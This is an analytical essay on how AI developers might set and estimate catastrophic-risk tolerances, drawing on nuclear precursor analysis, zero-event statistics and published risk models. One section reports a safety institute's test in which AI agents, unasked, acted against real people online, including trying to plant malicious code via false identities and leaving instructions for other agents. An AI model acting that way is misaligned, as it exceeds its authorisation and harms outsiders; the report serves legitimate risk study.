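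In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its policy, which separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds regular Risk Reports. It also dropped the promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Critics saw the change as a retreat, and the news site Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses".

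Anthropic may well be right about the effect of a single company pausing, but every company can make the same argument at once, as with the five companies that each add nothing. By publishing a stricter standard for the industry, Anthropic puts on record what it thinks would be safe, but the standard has no force until somebody imposes it. Companies may still pause without the promise that Anthropic dropped. In December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, noted that OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that Anthropic had delayed training new ones by six weeks. Without a stated limit, however, outsiders can't predict when a company will pause or for how long.

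European rules don't require developers to state the risk they accept as a probability. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice. Under the code's safety chapter, from July 2025, signatories must justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. In general they must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and allow a safety margin. They may add estimates of risk to the tiers but don't have to.

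### Who should set the level

A limit that a company sets for itself carries little authority, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limit, and Campos and colleagues want them to do so through democratic processes, as US aviation regulators do for aircraft. Until then, Campos and colleagues want developers to set and publish their own tolerance, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

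Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to developers deciding how much risk to accept, because they think that decision belongs to the public. They argue that AI companies and allied safety organisations have taken it over, replaced established safety methods with vague terms of their own, and used talk of an arms race to justify weaker standards than those for other safety-critical systems. On this view, a tolerance that a company sets for itself only makes a low standard look rigorous.

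Campos and colleagues make the general point that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one, implicit in the safeguards it chooses. Most outsiders can't tell what it is. This is a good reply to anyone who wants companies to avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable, since releasing a model already means accepting some. But it doesn't answer the criticism that companies' standards are weak. The invented developer's tolerance of 1 in 1,000 is five times the fictional limit that the nuclear method would give it. Critics can make that comparison only because the developer published its figure, and allowing such comparisons is the best reason to publish one.

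Publishing a figure does carry a risk, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West: a number that a company picked to suit itself could become law because no other was available. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or jurisdictions. Developers should therefore publish their reasoning along with the number, and regulators should treat both as a first proposal, open to negotiation.

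According to InfoCom, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and said that society should set them. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories can hardly compare perplexity values, and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Because it sets another capability threshold, society could agree to it without deciding how much risk of harm is acceptable.

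A regulator would also have a practical advantage over individual companies, because it could limit their combined risk. If ten developers each used up a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 per year, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 1% per year and nearly 10% over a decade, even though every developer stayed within its limit (these figures are again fictional). American rules for rocket launches addressed a smaller version of this problem by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards with a single limit of 100 in a million. A regulator could likewise start with the total risk the public will accept from all frontier developers and divide it among them. A single company can't do this, because it controls only its own share.

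## What does a record without catastrophes show?

The invented developer, whose figures are all fictional, has now offered its models for three years, and nobody has misused one to cause a billion-dollar cyberattack. None of the standard statistical methods for a record with no events gives the board much reason to conclude, as it would like to, that the company is within its tolerance of 1 in 1,000 per year.

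### Three quiet years

Let *p* be the yearly probability of the attack, and assume for now that *p* is constant and the years are independent. The chance of three years without an attack is then (1 − *p*)³. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05 gives 1 − *p* ≈ 0.368, so the bound is about 63% per year. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out only risks above that.

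A developer that tolerates a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe each year would need *n* years without one to support that tolerance at 95% confidence, where 0.999ⁿ is no more than 0.05. Dividing ln 0.05 by ln 0.999 gives 2,994.2, so it would need 2,995 years. Even ruling out an annual risk of 1 in 50 would take 149 years.

An upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, and the board may prefer a best estimate. That requires a prior, which describes how likely each value of *p* seemed before the data came in. Laplace's rule of succession treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and gives an estimate of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* attacks in *n* years. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, and gives (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1).

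| Method | After three quiet years | Quiet years needed to reach 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 95% upper bound | 63% | 2,995 |
| Laplace's rule | 1/5 = 20% | 998 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/4 = 12.5% | 499 |

The two priors give different results because they in effect add different numbers of imaginary years to the real ones. Laplace's rule adds two years, one of them with an attack. The Jeffreys prior adds one year with half an attack. Both start at 50%, but the three real years move the Jeffreys estimate further because they are combined with only one imaginary year instead of two.

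Hardly anyone would start at 50% for a billion-dollar attack. Suppose an analyst starts at 1 in 1,000 a year, as firmly as if she had watched for 1,000 years and seen one attack. After three quiet years, her estimate is 1 in 1,003. It still reflects almost entirely the opinion she started with, as would the estimate of a colleague who had started just as firmly at 1 in 50.

Laplace's rule also depends on the unit of time. If the developer counts 1,095 quiet days instead of three quiet years, the rule puts the chance of an attack in the next 365 days at 25%, up from 20%. (The upper bound stays at 63% either way.)

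Pooling records across the industry helps a little. Ten developers with three years each without a catastrophe would have 30 developer-years between them, which lowers the upper bound to 9.5% per year for each developer. That is still 95 times the tolerance, and it assumes that all ten have the same level of risk.

Engineers in other fields have had to make decisions with records about this short. The space shuttle had flown 24 times when *Challenger* broke up in 1986, and 24 successes support an upper bound of only about 12% on the risk of disaster per flight. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to weigh warnings of disaster, points out that the engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either, so the AI case differs only in degree. It argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities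 from experts. That seems right, but the difference in degree matters, because the shuttle engineers could at least examine seals from the boosters of earlier flights.

### Why a longer record could still mislead

The calculations so far have assumed that *p* stays the same. But a developer that releases a new generation of models every six months has, after three years, six half-year records for six different products. Suppose the yearly risk was 0.1% in the first year and quadrupled each year as the models improved (these figures are also fictional). The chance of getting through three years without an attack would be 0.999 × 0.996 × 0.984, or about 98%. The developer would therefore probably enter the fourth year with no attacks on its record, although the risk that year would be 6.4%, or 64 times the tolerance.

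Attackers change too. A filter that has worked for three years can fail within days once somebody publishes a way around it, and criminals who gave up in the first year may come back with a better method. Defenders also learn, so the risk could just as well be falling. The developer could give recent months more weight, but it would then be relying on even less data, and the record is already short.

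A clean record can also reflect a selection effect. Suppose 100 developers each run a 10% risk of catastrophe per year, and a catastrophe puts the responsible company out of business. After three years, about 73 remain. All of them have clean records, although each one's risk is 100 times the invented developer's tolerance. An outsider can correct for this by counting the 27 that failed, but no one could correct for a catastrophe that left no survivors.

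*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a case from physics where this mattered. Before the RHIC particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists considered whether it could produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They were reassured that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that if such disasters did happen, the only people around to ask the question would live in the rare places that had escaped, so they would see much the same evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. The effect is weak for the invented developer's chosen risk, a billion-dollar cyberattack, because it would leave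 plenty of witnesses, but it would be much stronger for human extinction.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The collider turned out to be safe on the corrected figures as well, but it had run for five years on a flawed safety report. This is the sort of error that Ord and colleagues are mainly concerned with. When experts conclude that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, what they have actually estimated is its chance if their argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then:

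P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The experts supply only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the disaster if their argument is sound. Suppose it is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

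A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They sort possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the right physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

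Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. The RHIC analysis took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so such a figure is very weak evidence of how safe the collider is.

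The invented developer's tolerance is far less extreme, but the formula still matters. Suppose its analysts argue that the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, well within the tolerance. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance their argument is flawed, because a filter they trusted doesn't stop skilled attackers, and that the yearly risk would then be 10%. The total risk is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.51%, which is five times the tolerance. If the analysts refined their argument until it gave 1 in a million, the total would fall only to 0.50%. To get within the tolerance, they would have to cut the chance of a flaw to about 0.9%, or limit the damage an attacker could do if the filter failed.

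Extra uncertainty could lower most risk estimates as easily as raise them, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall. A harder objection is that nobody knows what value to use for P(*X* | not *A*). Ord and colleagues admit this, but argue that rough values are enough to show which claims of safety need more support. Rough values work well for figures like one in a billion but less well for 1 in 1,000, where the verdict can depend on whether the analysts guess 10% or 1% for the flawed case. In the example above, a guess of 1% would put the total at about 0.06%, inside the tolerance.

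They advise having other people repeat the calculations, looking for independent arguments that would all have to fail for the assessment to be wrong, and appointing a team of devil's advocates to challenge the assessors. They also suggest checking whether the same argument correctly predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, as the nuclear industry has done for over forty years.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

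A precursor event is an incident in which some, but not all, of the steps leading to a catastrophe occur. In 1978 a review committee told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make more use of such events. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the resulting programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted.

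The method starts from reports that plants must file by law when certain things go wrong. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor screens out about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts enter the actual failures into a risk model of the plant and calculate the probability of core damage given those failures. If equipment was broken but had not yet been needed, they calculate how much the fault added to that probability while it lasted. Any result of at least 1 in a million generally counts as a precursor, and one of at least 1 in 1,000 as a "significant" precursor.

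As a simplified example of how these numbers are calculated, suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start. Both have happened, so the analyst gives each a probability of 1. In an NRC example, the chance that a generator is out for maintenance is 1.48%. If the operators would then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten (a made-up figure), the chance of core damage by this route is 0.148%, which makes the event a significant precursor. The answer still comes from a model, but generators break down and go in for repair often enough for engineers to count these events.

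The worst event on the NRC's list is a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. The analysts gave it a 40% chance of leading to core damage. An event at Davis-Besse in September 1977 is more instructive, although it scored only 1 in 1,000. A pressure relief valve stuck open there, and eighteen months later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the core melted. The analysts scored Davis-Besse afterwards, because the programme didn't exist at the time, but the list is good evidence that near misses can reveal a weakness that later causes an accident.

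In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received 165 reports, analysed 24 events and identified ten accident precursors, one of them from an inspection rather than a report. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors over ten years and attributes about 65% of their total risk to two of them. A count of near misses would give those two the same weight as each of the other 72.

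### Ten test runs out of 122

AI developers have begun to collect near misses of their own, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its *Incident Report* (2026), which is unusual in giving the number of test runs as well as the number of incidents. AISI ran a hacking exercise for AI agents on simulated networks 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet without being asked or authorised to, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

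The overall rate is 10 in 122 runs, or 8.2%, but it varies widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had such an incident in 9 of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, or 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 1 of 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs between them, which, by the method used above for quiet years, rules out only a rate above about 6.6%.

If the runs were independent, the 95% range around the overall rate would be roughly 4% to 15%. The true range is wider because the runs weren't quite independent. One agent left public messages with instructions and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI also says that most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity.

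The rate also doesn't carry over to ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, a combination the public can't get. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task couldn't be solved within its intended scope, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. Nobody had told the agents not to target outsiders. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed the people they targeted were part of the exercise.

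The incidents also don't match the invented developer's tolerance, which concerns criminals who misuse a model, because no criminal was involved. They show that such a model can attempt some of the steps in an attack, but they are closer precursors to a catastrophe in which a model escapes its operators' control. The developer would need a separate tolerance for that kind of catastrophe.

### The missing half of the calculation

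The yearly risk from incidents like these is roughly their number per year multiplied by the chance that any given one becomes a catastrophe. If a laboratory carried out 1,000 test runs a year under AISI's conditions, an incident rate of 8.2% would mean 82 incidents. To keep the yearly risk within 1 in 1,000, the chance of an incident becoming a catastrophe would have to be below about 1 in 82,000.

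None of the ten runs led to a catastrophe, but ten cases are too few to support an upper bound below 26% on the second factor. AISI would need about 246,000 harmless incidents to show by counting that it was below 1 in 82,000. The nuclear regulator avoids this problem by calculating the second factor from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. Nobody has comparable rates for the barriers that stopped these agents. One barrier was a volunteer's suspicion of a stranger's code, and AISI notes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more capable agent might get past the same people more often, so the second factor can rise while the number of incidents stays flat. A developer can try to estimate the second factor from a risk model, but can't infer it from the number of incidents.

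The count has problems too, because it depends on how hard people look for incidents. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and discovered the incident when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that AISI has since scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests. If a laboratory used to notice one incident in five and now notices four in five, its count will quadruple even if the models don't change. AISI is also tightening internet access in its tests, which should reduce the count even if the models become more inclined to misbehave.

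Even after decades of practice, the nuclear figures still depend on how events are screened and analyzed. The NRC believes that its counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low, because its screening then tended to discard failures that left a backup working. The simpler calculations it used until 1992 may have overstated the risk of some events. The NRC still concludes that safety has improved greatly, but it advises against judging the trend on precursors alone. AI developers have less evidence to use because they lack a long-standing common rule on what to report, and a company that looks for problems and reports them honestly can look more dangerous than one that doesn't look.

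Near misses are most useful for revealing routes to disaster that nobody had listed and judgements that have gone out of date. AISI had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. To track trends in near misses, a developer should run the same exercise on each new model with the same monitoring. When its monitoring improves, the developer should recheck stored transcripts from older models with the new methods, so that it doesn't mistake better detection for an increase in near misses.

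## How can probabilities be estimated without past cases?

Nobody has a record of billion-dollar cyberattacks through misuse of frontier models, but several steps on the way to such an attack happen often enough to study. Testers can measure how often a model's safeguards fail, security firms see thousands of break-ins, and insurers know what the break-ins cost. A risk model estimates each step separately, which limits guesswork to the steps without data. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress that an AI model's score on a dangerous task is only an input to this calculation, which should produce a likelihood and an amount of harm.

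### From ten attempts to 1 in 2,000

Suppose the invented developer's analysts write down four steps. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have already happened.

| Step | Estimate (fictional) | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals make a serious attempt to use the model in a major attack | 10 a year | The developer's logs, police reports |
| The attempt gets past the safeguards | 0.1 | Tests by hired attackers |
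| The attack succeeds | 0.05 | Records of past break-ins |
| The damage reaches $1 billion | 0.01 | Loss records, nearly all from smaller attacks |

On average, one attempt a year gets past the safeguards, one attack succeeds every 20 years, and one in a hundred successful attacks costs a billion dollars. The expected frequency of a billion-dollar loss is therefore 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the developer's tolerance.

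The evidence gets weaker further down the table, and small errors multiply. If each of the three probabilities could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. The yearly risk could then be anywhere from about 0.00002 to 0.0135, which is from less than one-fiftieth of the developer's tolerance to more than thirteen times it.

Those extremes require all three errors to be in the same direction. Monte Carlo simulation helps estimate how likely that is. A computer draws a value for each uncertain step from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the analysts are 90% sure that each probability is within a factor of three of their estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about 0.00007 and 0.0034, and about 27% exceed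 the tolerance.

The average result is about 0.00098, nearly twice the original 0.0005. The average is higher because correcting an estimate that is three times too low adds more than correcting one that is three times too high subtracts. For a single step estimated at 0.1, the corrected values are 0.3 and 0.033, which average 0.17. If the board wants a single probability, it should use 0.00098, which leaves almost none of the developer's comfortable margin.

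A risk model also lets the developer learn from tests. Suppose the analysts estimate a 0.1 chance that the safeguards fail, and are about as confident in it as if they had seen one failure in ten trials. Hired attackers then get past the safeguards in 6 of 20 attempts. The combined record is 7 failures in 30, or 0.23, which raises the yearly risk to about 0.0012, over the limit. Twenty tests of one step can therefore more than double an estimate that three years without a catastrophe could barely change. However, hired attackers may be more or less capable than the criminals the safeguards are meant to stop.

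### Trees and networks

The table above is one branch of an event tree, which starts from a first event and follows what could happen next, forking wherever a step can succeed or fail. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to its possible causes. It joins causes with "and" where all of them must occur and with "or" where any one is enough. If two independent causes have probabilities *A* and *B*, the chance that both occur is *A* × *B*, and the chance that at least one does is *A* + *B* − *A* × *B*. American nuclear regulators first used both kinds of tree on a large scale in 1975, to estimate the chance of a reactor disaster.

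A Bayesian network is more flexible. Analysts draw an arrow from each variable to those it influences, and specify the probability of each variable for every combination of its causes. When new evidence arrives about one variable, they can recalculate the others. But the number of probabilities doubles with each yes-or-no cause added, so a yes-or-no variable with three such causes needs 8, and one with ten needs 1,024.

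SaferAI combines a simple Bayesian network with Monte Carlo simulation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) choose a set of representative attacks and break each into measurable parts. They estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how AI at different levels of ability would change each part, and combine the answers. They have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks, but also intend it for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

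### SaferAI's nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the risk from nine kinds of attack, ranging from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state's best hackers stealing missile designs. It estimates the expected yearly damage from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage per successful attack.

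In the most detailed example, criminal groups of about ten people hold small and medium-sized companies to ransom. The model assumes 10 such groups, each launching 200 attacks a year without useful help from AI. About 6.4% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the total is about $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of success at each step of an attack, with the steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. For instance, the chance of moving from the first computer into the rest of the network is 65%, and the chance of then collecting the victim's files is 90%.

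Even this part, where data exist, takes a lot of judgement. One security company reported an average ransom about four times another's. Two sources reported that roughly 30% of victims pay, while a third reported 56%. SaferAI checked the result by scaling it up to the whole ransomware business, which gave ransom payments of about $600 million a year, compared with a recorded worldwide total of $813 million for 2024. That is encouraging, although the scaling assumes everyone in the business earns about the same.

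To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI needed benchmarks that roughly measure what attackers do. It considered about two dozen and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. SaferAI ranked Cybench's hacking exercises by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and SaferAI had to rank those tasks itself, mostly with the help of language models. Experts then imagined an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, and estimated how each part of the attack would change if criminals had it. For example, they used BountyBench to estimate the number of criminal groups and Cybench to estimate the cost of recovering encrypted data. SaferAI acknowledges that neither benchmark fits ransom negotiations well.

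But real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench that SaferAI knew of had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. SaferAI added up these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than 113. That run had 14 tasks, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although the system had solved only two of those 14 and three harder ones. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of a hypothetical system, and nobody knows whether the real one is more or less useful to a criminal.

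SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom made estimates for the ransomware model. The model had ten parts and five levels of ability, so each expert had to supply 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. Finding people to do this for all nine models was impractical, so SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible ones.

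According to the models, AI as it stood in autumn 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in invoice fraud. Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but part of the fall comes from the shape of the estimates. Those without AI had a long upper tail, which raised their average, whereas the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average could drop even if AI had no effect.

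The ranges were very wide. These are the simulated experts' figures for ransomware against smaller companies, assuming criminals have full use of the AI of autumn 2025:

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Total damage per year | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

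The top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely total is almost the same as the $102 million estimated without AI, but comparing the two doesn't show how much difference AI makes. The $102 million comes from multiplying single best guesses, while the most likely value of a lopsided range is well below its average. For an AI that could solve every task up to the hardest one SaferAI selected, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion.

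The human experts expected AI to do considerably more damage than the simulated experts predicted. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large. SaferAI accepts that the estimates from its other eight models may therefore be too low.

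The invented developer couldn't compare any of these totals directly with its tolerance, because it has promised to keep the probability of a single attack costing $1 billion below 1 in 1,000. The $102 million comes from about 128 successful attacks of less than $1 million each, and even if such attacks cost $1.75 billion a year, no single one would cost $1 billion. Murray and colleagues note that rare, enormous losses probably account for much of the expected damage, that experts find them hard to include in an average, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given loss. The developer would need to model these rare, enormous losses separately.

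SaferAI also left out safeguards and assumed that criminals could use all of the AI's capabilities, because determined attackers could still get around frontier models' protections. It suggests adding a factor for safeguards as they improve. In the invented developer's model, that factor is the 0.1 in the second row, and it is the number the developer can control most.

### A network for a threshold

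*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a 2026 white paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, is about how to tell when AI has made the risk intolerable, whereas SaferAI asks how much damage a type of attack will cause. The paper finds that the cyber thresholds in developers' frameworks typically lack a specific threat model, and proposes using Bayesian networks to connect the thresholds to evidence. The aim is a numerical threshold that can trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

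Its case study is phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. AI can write more convincing messages, tailor them to each victim and send many more of them, but it can also help filter them out. SaferAI's models follow a single path of attack against defences that don't react, whereas a network can include defences as variables, so the estimated risk can fall when defenders improve. This matters for a developer whose risk tolerance covers a whole year, because attackers and defenders will both change their methods in that time.

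The extra realism requires more probabilities, and there are few data for estimating them. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so if criminals change their messages in response to better filters and defenders then change the filters again, the analyst has to model each round separately. By design, the paper doesn't propose a definitive threshold, so the invented developer can use it to organise its evidence but has no figure to check its own estimate against. The four-step product is easier to use for a quick decision, but the network is probably better for deciding which tests to run next, because it shows how several sources of evidence bear on the same variable.

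### How to ask an expert

When data are insufficient, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts. SaferAI used a variant of the Delphi survey called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. For each question, experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, before giving their final answers privately.

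Discussion among experts brings out arguments that one expert alone might miss. In SaferAI's workshop, some experts pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. One gang demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners, which AI doesn't help with. But a confident speaker can sway everyone in a discussion, and the discussion can't show whether the group is right.

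The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts before combining their estimates. Analysts ask the experts questions from their field whose answers only the analysts know, such as last year's losses in an unpublished set of insurance claims. Each expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The analysts score how well the ranges match the true answers and how narrow they are. Very wide ranges add little even if they always contain the truth, but narrow ranges that usually miss are worse. The final estimate gives more weight to experts who did well on both measures.

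Suppose one of the invented developer's experts gives ranges for 20 test questions, and only 14 contain the true answer. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about 1% of the time, so this expert is probably overconfident and should get little weight. Without the test, the developer would have taken the expert's narrow ranges as a sign of knowledge.

SaferAI gave its experts equal weight. It had no known answers to score them against, so it checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's, as they arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One estimate was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another expert gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Scoring the experts on test questions would probably have reduced the influence of such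 answers. But nobody can score an expert on billion-dollar attacks through misuse of AI, and accuracy on last year's insurance claims may be a poor guide to accuracy on those attacks.

### Forecasts of a man-made epidemic

Biologists have even fewer past cases to use. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how AI developments would change it. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on companies' models, the median estimate fell back to 0.4%.

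Most of the experts thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already reached it. The institute has found similar errors elsewhere. In a tournament it held in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

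These misses concern the speed of AI progress, and an expert who misjudges that can still be right about how a given ability would change the risk. Asking "if AI can do this, how high is the risk?" separates the two judgments. Now that a model has passed the test, the experts should answer again, rather than have their 0.3% simply replaced with 1.5%. They may have pictured the world of the 2030s when they first answered, with different safeguards and different terrorists. The same problem affects SaferAI's estimates for AI systems that did not exist when its experts answered.

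### What 153 novices in a laboratory can show

An experiment can replace an expert's guess for a single step. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 77 novices access to AI models, while another 76 relied on the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with 5 in the other group (6.6%).

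The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The success rate with AI was about 0.8 times the rate without it, but a standard 95% range for that ratio is about 0.2 to 2.8. The group with AI did better in four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances.

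Such a result can be used directly in a risk model. Murray and colleagues describe earlier estimates that start from a hypothetical trial in which AI raises the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The analysts then estimated how much this would increase the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. The real trial replaces the hypothetical number with a measured one, but it covers only one step. It didn't test whether novices could obtain dangerous material or release a virus, how much AI helps trained biologists, or what 2026 models can do. Even so, it is a good reason to doubt confident claims that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into capable virologists.

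### Missing paths and linked steps

A product of steps covers only the path that the analysts thought of. The invented developer's estimate covers criminals who get past its safeguards, but criminals could also steal the model and run it without safeguards. Suppose, again with fictional figures, that the chance of a theft is 10% a year and that the thieves and their customers then make the same ten attempts. This path adds 0.1 × 10 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The total rises to 0.001, exactly the tolerance, even though none of the original four numbers was wrong.

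*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, concludes that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of it. The methods are therefore poorly suited to showing that a system is safe enough, which requires an upper bound. This criticism deserves some weight because Jackson and Murray, who led the two modelling efforts described above, helped write the paper. SaferAI's models do leave out whole types of attack, which makes the total too low, but "lower bound" is slightly too strong for them because they also leave out safeguards and improving defences, which makes the estimate for each attack too high.

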